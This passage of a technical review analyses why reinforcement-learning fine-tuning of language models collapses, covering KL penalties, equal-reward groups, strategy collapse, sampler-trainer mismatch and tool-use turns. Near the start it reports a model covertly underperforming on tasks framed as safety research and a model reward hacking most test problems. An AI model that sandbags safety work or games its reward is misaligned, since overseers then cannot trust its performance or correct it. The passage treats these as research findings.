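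The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives one reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. In it, training on a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over habits that earn reward without any thought about the grader. If the tasks are varied enough, this holds even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start. Evidence from real models is less clear. In December 2026, an attempt to replicate growing reward-seeking on Olmo 3 failed. The effect could still occur in other models, but this failure counts against treating reward-seeking as a standard result of longer RL.

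Even developers with full access to a training run cannot always explain drift. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matching tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

### What a KL penalty holds in place

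A KL penalty discourages all change from the reference model, including changes in traits that the checker does not score. It discourages new habits much more strongly than the loss of old ones. Suppose a phrase that the reference model uses once in a million answers starts to appear in 10% of them. With everything else unchanged, KL(π‖π₀) is 1.06, which gives a penalty of 0.042 at the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. To offset this, the phrase would have to add about 0.42 to the reward of every answer containing it. If the model instead drops a habit that appeared in 1% of its answers, the penalty is only 0.0004.

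One reason the KL penalty made so little difference to forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments may be its direction. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the opposite divergence, KL(π₀‖π), predicts forgetting, and the penalty doesn't directly limit it. The penalty also applies only to the training prompts. In a run on mathematics, it never compares the two models' answers to a medical question, so those answers stay in place only as far as the two subjects share parameters.

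If the reference model is the SFT checkpoint, the penalty also makes it harder to correct that checkpoint's faults and recover abilities that SFT damaged. It limits useful learning as well as drift. In the runs described earlier, penalties strong enough to prevent a shortcut or keep entropy steady also lowered reward or accuracy. A developer who cares about one trait, such as readable reasoning, will usually learn more by measuring it at every checkpoint than by limiting change in general.

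## From equal rewards to collapse

Equal rewards alone should make performance stall. For performance to fall, something else has to change the weights, and the studies that report collapses give conflicting explanations of what that is.

### A run that froze

The post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes the simplest case, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, with groups of eight answers and a KL penalty of weight 0.001. The reward was minus the distance between the summary's length and 20 characters, so a summary of exactly 20 characters earned the maximum, 0. Less than 1% of the way through the data, the model began to fill its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. Every answer then had the same length and the same reward, and learning stopped.

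The post calls this reward hacking, but the behaviour earned a very low reward. A 256-token completion scores −236 even if each token is only one character long. The model degraded first, and equal rewards then kept it from recovering. Only the KL penalty still had any effect. It reduced the divergence to about 0.05, but the reward stayed flat for the rest of the run.

A successful reward hack can also remove the variance in rewards. Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of its test problems. At that rate, about 99% of groups of eight responses would contain only hacks, and if the hack always works, all the responses in such a group get the same reward. By the time this happens, true performance has already fallen.

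### A coding model that got worse

Aphale and Liu give the most detailed account of equal rewards leading to a decline. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. For RL, they kept only problems that a middle checkpoint had solved between 1 and 14 times in 16 attempts, so that most would provide a training signal at the start.

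The table shows averages over three random seeds, measured on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a programming benchmark.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 in a larger test, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% → 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% → 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% → 59.4% |
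| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% → 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% → 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before RL did worst during RL with every seed. In the one seed the paper describes in detail, its pass@10 fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200, then recovered to 33.1% by step 400. The 1.0-epoch model reached 82.4% at step 250 and stayed close to that.

The difference is much smaller in the larger test, which used 128 attempts per problem instead of 20. After RL, the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch models were 4.4 points apart. The paper doesn't explain why the 1.0-epoch model scored around 80% late in training but 59.7% in the larger test. All five models lost some pass@10, and the one with the most SFT lost the most, so the decline is probably real but smaller than it looks in the training curves.

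DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B didn't collapse under the same recipe. RL raised its pass@10 by 0.3 to 2.4 points at every SFT depth. Its pass@1 was 35% to 41% before RL, and at those success rates only 2% to 3% of groups of eight have zero reward variance. This fits the idea that equal rewards do harm, but DeepSeek is also a larger model from another family, and its entropy was higher at every depth.

### Testing the five-stage loop

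Aphale and Liu explain the decline as a loop:

1. Long SFT lowers the model's entropy.
2. The eight answers in a group become nearly identical, and the success rate falls towards zero.
3. Most groups then have equal rewards.
4. The gradient almost disappears, so the model can't move back towards correct answers.
5. Momentum and weight decay wear down its remaining ability, which makes the earlier stages worse.

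The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The 5.8-epoch model's pass@1 fell from 18.7% to 8.5% by step 50, then to 2.0% by step 200. At success rates of 18.7% and 8.5%, the expected shares of zero-variance groups are 19% and 49%. By this estimate, about 60% of the fall happened while at least half the groups still provided a signal. These shares are estimated from test scores, so the real ones may have been higher.

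Near-identical answers also don't explain a falling average. Suppose a model solves each of 40 problems 20% of the time, then settles at random on one of its usual answers to each problem. It will always solve about eight problems and never solve the others, so its pass@1 will still be about 20%. Something must have pushed the Qwen model towards wrong answers.

The model's answers to the same problem still varied at step 200. A model that repeats one answer per problem has the same pass@10 as pass@1. This model's pass@1 was 2.0% and its pass@10 was 17.6%, close to the 18.3% it would have if it had the same 2.0% chance of solving every problem on each try. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the point where the answer begins, so a value near zero is weak evidence about how much the rest of the program varied.

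The partial recovery is also hard to explain with the loop, in which each stage should make the next one worse. The model may have recovered by learning from the few groups that still contained a success. At a success rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of eight have unequal rewards, and GRPO gives a lone success in such a group a large advantage.

Two remedies failed, each tested with one seed. A KL penalty of weight 0.01 lowered the 5.8-epoch model's best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%, and the 1.0-epoch model's from 82.4% to 68.4%. Label smoothing is a form of SFT that gives every token in the vocabulary a small share of the target probability. It raised entropy before RL and increased pass@1 to 60.0%, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during RL.

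The label-smoothing run is hard to reconcile with the theory that equal rewards start the decline. At a success rate of 60%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight have equal rewards. Pass@1 can't exceed pass@10, so if the scores before and during RL are comparable, the model lost most of its ability within the first 50 steps, even though nearly every group provided a training signal at the start.

### What could have moved the weights

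A KL penalty can't explain the original decline, because those runs had none. Even in runs that have one, it seems an unlikely cause of collapse. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) derives that when all rewards in a group are equal, only the penalty remains in the GRPO objective, and Yu and colleagues make the same point about their run on MATH. But the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, so it could undo what the model learned from RL, with no obvious way to make it much worse than it was at the start.

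Weight decay is far too weak to change the weights much. Aphale and Liu give a weight decay of 0.001 for SFT and a learning rate of one millionth for RL. If they used the same decay in RL, it would shrink the weights by less than one part in two million over 400 steps.

Momentum fades too quickly to sustain a decline from step 50 to step 200. At the usual setting of 0.9, a gradient's influence falls to 0.5% of its initial strength after 50 steps, and the momentum left when the signal stops adds up to less than ten ordinary steps.

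The remaining updates come from groups whose rewards still differ. When one answer in eight succeeds, the update moves the model towards that answer and away from the average of the seven failures. Much of the difference between the success and the failures is incidental, such as a variable name or the order of two lines. Moving away from the failures also doesn't necessarily move the model towards a correct answer. All prompts share the same weights, so the update also changes answers to other problems, including those whose own groups provide no signal to correct the change. Adam's rescaling can make this worse, because it gradually enlarges the remaining gradient when the total shrinks.

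We can't tell from the data whether the cause is noise in these small groups or a consistent push through the shared weights. Either could explain why the 5.8-epoch model did worst with all three seeds, because random changes to a trained model usually make it worse too. Rerunning the training with many more rollouts per prompt would help tell them apart, because it would reduce the noise without removing the interference between prompts.

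### How shared weights can cause a collapse

The best evidence that shared weights can cause a collapse comes from RL without a checker. In this method, the model answers each problem several times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority answer. Accuracy often improves at first, but later it falls while the reward approaches its maximum. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. An earlier study found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more.

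Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of problems matters. Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers, and z is the log-odds of one of them. Part of z is specific to the problem, and part comes from a parameter that all the problems share, with strength λ. On average, training changes each problem's log-odds at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

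Here η is the step size and F is the push that majority voting gives a problem towards its current majority answer. The first term is the problem's own training signal, which shrinks as the number of problems grows. The second is the average push over all problems, which doesn't shrink.

If half the problems favour each answer, the average push is zero. But chance creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as the problems are undecided. With three samples per problem, a problem counts as undecided until its favourite answer has a probability of about 79%. More problems make each one slower to decide, which gives the shared imbalance more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the collapse set in once

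$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)} \approx 2.6$$

where a is the size of each problem's initial log-odds and F* is the push at the 79% mark. If the favourite answers start at 62%, this works out at about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 130 for λ = 0.2.

Ding then tested the idea by training a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Here the equal rewards are clearly a result of the collapse, because they appear as the model settles on one answer for everything.

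With a real checker, a shared change that makes answers wrong would normally lower some rewards, and training would reverse it. That correction requires groups with at least one success, so it probably weakens as successes become rare. Ding's result also doesn't support the idea that low entropy generally causes collapse, because models that started with higher entropy collapsed more.

### The Echo Trap

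*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that act over several turns on four tasks: a "bandit" game of choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping on a simulated website. The shopping agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the others had 0.5 billion. Their developer had already post-trained all of them. Each batch contained 16 rollouts for each of eight prompts.

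The bandit and Sokoban agents improved and then collapsed, though the collapse came later under PPO than under GRPO. The shopping agent started from a high reward and didn't collapse. Early in the bandit runs, the agents reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean. Later they repeated the same phrases, and the average length of their reasoning fell from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap.

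They compared when the spread of rewards fell, when the reward peaked or fell, and when the gradient norm spiked:

| PPO run | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

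In the bandit run, the reward kept rising for about 50 steps after the spread reached its lowest point. A low spread therefore doesn't cause immediate harm, and may just mean the agent has settled on a good choice. The fall in spread gave 50 steps' warning on the frozen lake and none in Sokoban. The gradient spikes came with or after the change in reward, so they look more like a sign of damage than what started it.

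Wang and colleagues also changed the reward variance directly by training only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. On the frozen lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

Removing low-variance prompts helped, which suggests that they were producing harmful updates. PPO's learned value estimate is a likely cause, because when it is wrong, even a group with equal rewards produces an update. The runs also included an entropy bonus, which acts on every prompt regardless of its rewards.

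### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, measured these contributions on prompts sorted into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same in every group. The penalty and bonus therefore made up much of the update on prompts with low reward variance. *RAGEN-2* argues that they push the model towards the same generic reasoning whatever the prompt.

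To detect this, the researchers checked which prompt in the batch made each piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, this is usually the prompt it was written for. The share of correct matches fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. An agent can therefore write varied reasoning that has little to do with its prompt.

*RAGEN-2* then trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The paper presents this as direct causal evidence. The results do show that the model learns much less from low-variance prompts, but they are weak evidence that such prompts actively damage it, because an agent trained on all the prompts reached only 12.9%, slightly better than the two low-variance runs.

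Adjusting the strength of the penalty and bonus changed entropy but rarely made the reasoning more specific or improved performance, which is further evidence against the idea that they caused the generic reasoning. Dropping low-variance prompts worked better, and raised PPO's average success over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The advantage disappeared on a very slippery version of the frozen lake, probably because luck then caused most of the variance.

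A related problem arose in a much larger system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that the Qwen team trained, with SFT and then RL, to predict how a terminal, website or phone would respond to an agent's actions. Each turn of a recorded episode could serve as a training example. When the team used several turns from the same episode, the examples shared long identical openings and training quickly collapsed. Using only one turn per episode solved the problem.

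The developers relate this to the Echo Trap, but they don't show that reward variance fell. Shared weights could also explain it. Their episodes averaged 13.4 turns, so if every turn became an example, 128 examples would come from only about ten episodes. Updates from such similar prompts would tend to push the weights in the same direction, and any error in that direction would add up instead of averaging out.

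### Collapse onto one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, attribute collapse to the loss of alternative strategies. They trained Qwen and Phi models on mathematics with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly in runs with each algorithm. Adding a penalty based on KL or JS divergence didn't prevent the drop. When the researchers prompted the models to use particular solution methods, they found that the models were losing the ability to do so.

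DAPO can collapse even though its dynamic sampling removes every group with equal rewards, so equal rewards aren't necessary for a collapse.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a set of answers that become more or less likely together when the weights change. They prove that, while accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, RL will very probably concentrate almost all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy on a varied set of problems. They conclude that training eventually pushes the number of usable strategies below this minimum, and accuracy collapses.

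The second step is less convincing than the first. A model that keeps one reliable strategy for each problem can solve every problem. In the small softmax example, the model used route A for 96% of its answers and was still right 99% of the time. The minimum also counts strategies over the whole test set and includes an unspecified constant, so one strategy per problem might be enough to meet it. On the GPQA science questions, accuracy didn't collapse. Huang and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply there because the questions have only four possible answers, but the result still shows that a model can concentrate on few strategies without losing accuracy.

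The theory also provides a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

For each answer in a group, v is the direction in which the model's token scores would have to move to make that answer more likely. The index is 1 when the directions are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. Huang and colleagues used models that hadn't yet been through this training to set an alarm threshold of 1.013. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold well before it surged and accuracy fell. Because the threshold is so close to the normal value, crossing it can show that a change has begun, but not how soon accuracy will drop.

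Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another model writes four short descriptions of different ways to solve each problem, and a separate group of rollouts follows each one. During training, a penalty keeps any one strategy from growing faster than the others:

$$\mathcal{J}_S = \text{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z - z^{\text{ref}})\right)$$

Here z lists the average log-probability of the correct answers for each strategy, z^ref lists the same values for the model before RL, and U gives every strategy an equal share. The penalty is zero when all the strategies have grown equally, so it doesn't stop them from improving together. At test time, the model chooses its own strategy.

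With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method, a difference of about four problems out of 30. On MATH-500 it scored 86.8%, compared with 84.3%. Qwen2.5-7B gained between 1.6 and 3.4 points on four benchmarks. Adding the strategy descriptions without the penalty helped little or not at all, so balancing the strategies seems to matter. The results support preserving strategies as a remedy for collapse, even if the proposed explanation for the collapse is incomplete.

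### Cause, symptom or early warning

Rewards often become equal because the model already succeeds almost every time, has adopted a hack that always works, or is stuck on one bad answer. Equal rewards can then make any damage last, as in the run that froze at 256 tokens. They may also contribute to a decline when most answers are wrong, because the model loses the signal that would correct harmful changes from training on other prompts. The evidence for this is indirect, and Aphale and Liu's model had lost much of its ability before most of its groups were expected to have equal rewards.

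The share of zero-variance groups is a useful but unreliable warning of collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to give shorter answers, reports that the share stayed below 35% in stable runs. In the runs that collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. But in the MATH run that Yu and colleagues analysed, the share was already above 50% early in training. In Ghosh and colleagues' runs, almost every prompt provided a signal at first. A substantial fraction eventually stopped doing so in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, but the training reward levelled off instead of collapsing. A sharp rise within one run is therefore more informative than any fixed threshold, especially if the average reward is low or falling.

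When a group's rewards are nearly equal, dividing by their tiny spread could make trivial differences in length matter. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* also suggests that some of these groups do direct harm because their advantages become extremely large, but this overstates the danger, since no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9.

Entropy was an earlier warning sign in Aphale and Liu's runs. Across 15 runs, entropy at step 10 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the best pass@10 the model later reached, compared with 0.69 for entropy before RL. They suggest stopping a run if entropy more than halves between steps 10 and 150, but they chose this threshold using the same Qwen models, so it may not suit other models.

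The variety of answers can collapse even when the rewards in a group differ. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that most updates go to problems the model already solves often. A group with seven right answers and one wrong one still produces an update, which makes the usual solution more likely but adds almost nothing to pass@k at large k. Giving these problems less weight improved average pass@k but noticeably lowered pass@1.

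An experiment could show how much equal rewards contribute to a fall in performance, but none of these studies included it. Researchers would save a checkpoint just before the decline and continue training from it twice, once as before and once with new prompts that the model solves about half the time. If only the first run collapsed, and this happened again with several seeds, restoring the variance in rewards would have prevented the fall.

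## Collapses with other causes

Some runs collapse even though most groups still contain both right and wrong answers. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. At those rates, a group of eight answers has at most a 17% chance of receiving equal rewards. Ordinary GRPO still collapsed, after peaking at 73% training accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another. Changing only the number format used for the model's arithmetic raised accuracy to 99% and kept training stable. At 99%, at least 92% of groups of eight have equal rewards, so the stable run ended with far less reward variance than the runs that collapsed.

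### Two engines, two probabilities

The number format matters because RL systems usually run the model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, samples the answers quickly, and a training engine computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example from a four-bit format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The engines therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and nominally on-policy training becomes partly off-policy.

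Most, but not all, of the differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the engines on an answer in which Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that". The training engine's most likely token after "states" was a colon with a line break. In a run with a smaller model, the engines' probabilities for a few tokens differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

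The importance ratio measures the mismatch for a whole answer y, made up of tokens y_t:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y|x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

If the training engine makes every token 0.1% less likely, the ratio is 0.99 after 10 tokens, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.0003 after 8,000. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel. *Relax* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.0122 in log-probability per token for Qwen3-4B. If differences of that size were randomly positive or negative, the ratio for an 8,000-token answer would typically be off by a factor of about three.

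GRPO's clipping doesn't correct the mismatch between the engine that generates answers and the one used for training. The training engine usually computes both the old and new probabilities, so the ratio that GRPO clips doesn't include the generating engine's probability.

### How a small mismatch grows

SFT works well on text from an entirely different model, so it is surprising that rounding errors can ruin RL. Marek and Ryabinin explain this by splitting the expected update at one point in an answer into two parts:

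$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s} + \text{Cov}_q(R,\,s)$$

Here q is the sampler's next-token distribution, R is the reward or advantage, s is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely in the training engine, and s̄ is the average of s. The covariance is the useful signal. The other term is zero when the engines agree, but when they differ and the expected reward is positive, it pulls the trainer towards the sampler.

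In the small softmax model, this pull changes a token's score in proportion to q − p, where q is the sampler's probability for the token and p is the trainer's. Suppose the trainer gives a token 50% and the sampler, because of rounding, gives it 51%. If the sampler never changed, the pull would stop once the trainer reached 51%. But the sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, and the same rounding error puts it at 52%, so the pull continues.

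Subtracting the group's mean reward weakens the pull but doesn't remove it, because a promising opening still has a positive expected advantage and an opening with a mistake has a negative one. The pull disappears when all the rewards in a group are equal, so under GRPO this kind of collapse can happen only when rewards within a group differ.

Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea by adding fixed random noise to the weights of the sampler. Runs collapsed sooner with more noise. With one standard correction, runs were stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed at about step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. Runs with their own method, score centering, which subtracts s̄ from every update, stayed stable at all three levels. These were short runs with deliberately severe mismatch, so they don't directly show that ordinary mismatch causes collapse in longer ones.

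*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates the effect of this mismatch with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a validation score of 0.534. Since only the sampler differed, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

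GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B gave the same result with three random seeds. In one vLLM run, reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. The KL divergence between the old and updated policies, computed in the training engine, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so monitoring it would have provided no early warning.

### Corrections and higher precision

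Multiplying each answer's gradient by its importance ratio would correct the mismatch on average, but a few answers with huge ratios could dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio at a constant, and masking discards anything whose ratio is above a threshold. Both add some bias but reduce noise. Developers can apply either method to single tokens or to whole answers. Ratios for single tokens are less noisy, but they ignore any mismatch in the text before the token.

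Qi and colleagues compared these options on their 1,460 problems. BF16 (the usual format) and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. The next representable number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16.

| Method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73–84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with token-level truncation, BF16 | 82–88% | Collapsed later |
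| GRPO with answer-level masking, BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 for both engines | 99% | Stable |

Training in BF16 while sampling in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made sampling almost three times slower. Qi and colleagues call low precision the root cause of the mismatch. However, a smaller mismatch doesn't always improve the result. On Qwen3-4B, *Relax* cut the average difference between the engines from 0.0122 to 0.0016 by switching to FP16. The model learned faster at first with FP16, but the final rewards with and without it were within 0.03 of each other.

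The corrections can also work well together. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncated token ratios with the rejection of whole answers that had too much accumulated mismatch nearly matched the exact sampler. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such results show that a method works in the setting tested, not that its gradient estimate is correct.

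Even a perfect correction optimises the model as the training engine runs it, but users get the version the inference engine runs. *Sampler Replay* (2026) therefore proposes improving the sampler's policy directly.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference between the training and inference engines can change which experts the router selects, and the two engines may then produce very different probabilities for the same token.

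Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference between the engines in log-odds, ε. If the training engine gives a token probability p, its importance ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

ε stayed close to zero in a model without experts, but in a mixture-of-experts model it was usually small and occasionally very large, especially when the engines selected different experts in many layers. After RL, e^ε averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. If the correction used the exact ratio, a few tokens would cause most of the noise in the update.

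The formula also shows a problem with fixed caps. If e^ε is 5, the ratio is 3 for a token with 50% probability but only 1.04 for one with 99% probability. A cap of 2 would change the first ratio but not the second, although the engines differ equally on both tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues instead tighten the cap as p rises. Their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

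Another remedy is to record which experts the sampler used and reuse them in training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that this stabilised training, and names routing differences as the main source of instability in mixture-of-experts models. Collapse can also happen without routing differences, as it did in Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts. A related method reuses the routes chosen by an older copy of the model, but *PR2* (2026) points out that this may keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would select.

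### Stale rollouts

The sampler and trainer can also differ because the sampler is using older weights. Some agent tasks take minutes and others take hours or days, so large systems keep training while the slower episodes finish. A single answer may come from several successive checkpoints.

PPO's clipping works better against stale rollouts than against numerical mismatch, because it was designed for a policy that has changed since it produced the samples. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the sampler only every 64 steps, PPO and DAPO did not collapse. Both collapsed when the sampler was up to date but stored its numbers in 8 bits. With stale rollouts, score centering worked best when combined with truncation or masking. A developer can tell staleness from numerical mismatch by loading the same checkpoint into both the training and sampling engines, since any gap that remains is numerical.

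### Empty turns and tool output

Using tools over several turns can also make training unstable. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Training was smooth when the model had one turn, but with several turns the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed. The interpreter's output is unlike the text the model learned from, so the model's next turn becomes more erratic. That turn then serves as input for the one after it, and in one example the fourth turn was nonsense.

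Unlikely tokens produce large gradients. With only two possible tokens, sampling the one with a probability of 1% gives a gradient 99 times as large as sampling the other, for the same advantage. Clipping also sets no upper limit on the probability ratio of a token in a failed answer, so if earlier updates from the same batch have raised the token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, its gradient is multiplied by ten.

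SimpleTIR excludes from the update any episode with a void turn, which is a turn that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The model scored 50.5% on AIME 2024 with this filter and 20.8% without it. Ignoring the least likely tokens instead gave 23.3%, and ignoring those with the highest ratios gave 26.3%. Ending an episode at its first void turn but still training on it gave 26.1%. This suggests that much of the harm came from penalising whole episodes, including their sound early turns. These runs started from base models, and the paper mentions that developers often use SFT first to make such training more stable.

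A separate problem is failing to mask the tool's output, which the RL loss should skip because the model didn't write it. Without the mask, a failed episode would train the model to make the interpreter's output less likely. SFT on terminal output helped the agents in *Don't Mask the Environment*, but SFT only raises the probability of its target text, while RL also lowers the probability of text from failed episodes. Xue and colleagues masked the output correctly and still saw collapses, so a correct mask isn't enough to prevent them. Their experiments don't measure how much damage a missing mask does.

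### Penalties that spill over

Penalising failed answers can also make correct ones less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found this effect in single-turn GRPO and named it lazy likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) linked it to collapse in agents that answer questions with a search engine.

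In their runs, the probability of correct answers first stayed flat while reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it declined slowly while reward kept rising and gradients looked normal. The probability then dropped sharply, entropy and gradients surged, and reward collapsed. The researchers also ran single GRPO updates on individual questions, using only groups with both successes and failures. By steps 120 to 140, an update made correct answers less likely for more than half of these questions.

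Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to failed episodes that begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed episodes retrieved the same documents as a successful one. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so a query that appears in every success and only some failures is still reinforced on balance. Their theorem also requires the failed answers to be unlikely, which gives them larger gradients, and to have internal representations similar to those of the correct ones.

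The proposed remedy adds a penalty when a step in an answer with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at about step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on seven question-answering tests was 48.0% with the penalty, compared with 35.0% for plain GRPO's best checkpoint before it collapsed.

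Deng and colleagues object that a mismatch between engines doesn't explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO on these tasks. One possible reason, based on Marek and Ryabinin's analysis, is that PPO learns to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer, and an accurate estimate would cancel the pull towards the sampler. Both mechanisms could therefore contribute to these collapses.

### An SFT loss that stays on

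Some developers keep training on examples during RL to stop the model from straying. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, combined the two losses in a model that analyses data by writing code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{RL}$$

When γ, the weight on SFT, was fixed at a high value, reward rose briefly and then declined, while entropy collapsed. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the examples' rigid reasoning patterns. The low weight on RL could explain slow progress, but not a decline. Training also failed with too little SFT. With γ at zero, reward fell almost from the start, and at 0.2 it rose unsteadily before collapsing. Lowering γ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 kept training stable.

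Qiao and colleagues took the RL loss from DAPO, which discards any group of responses that all receive the same reward. For those groups, they used the SFT loss alone. The SFT loss therefore gains influence as more groups have equal rewards, whatever the value of γ.

### Telling the causes apart

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) lists what to check first when common symptoms appear in small-budget training. If probability ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts model, Verma advises checking the largest ratio and how the router spreads tokens over the experts. This fits the measurements of Yu, Zhao and colleagues. The book's warnings about number formats may apply less widely. One chapter title calls an FP8 cache (which stores the results for earlier tokens in 8 bits) "unsafe for RL", but Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-parameter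 model trained stably for 800 steps with an FP8 sampler, though a longer run might have failed.

The table compares the order of events. Entries marked "Expected" are predictions from the mechanism. For the last two causes, the final column describes training reward, which the researchers tracked instead of held-out accuracy. A matching pattern only suggests a cause. To confirm it, a developer can adapt the restart test suggested for equal rewards and change only one thing, such as the sampler's precision or the weight of the SFT loss.

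| Cause | Reward variance | Entropy | Gradient norm | Sampler–trainer gap | Held-out accuracy |
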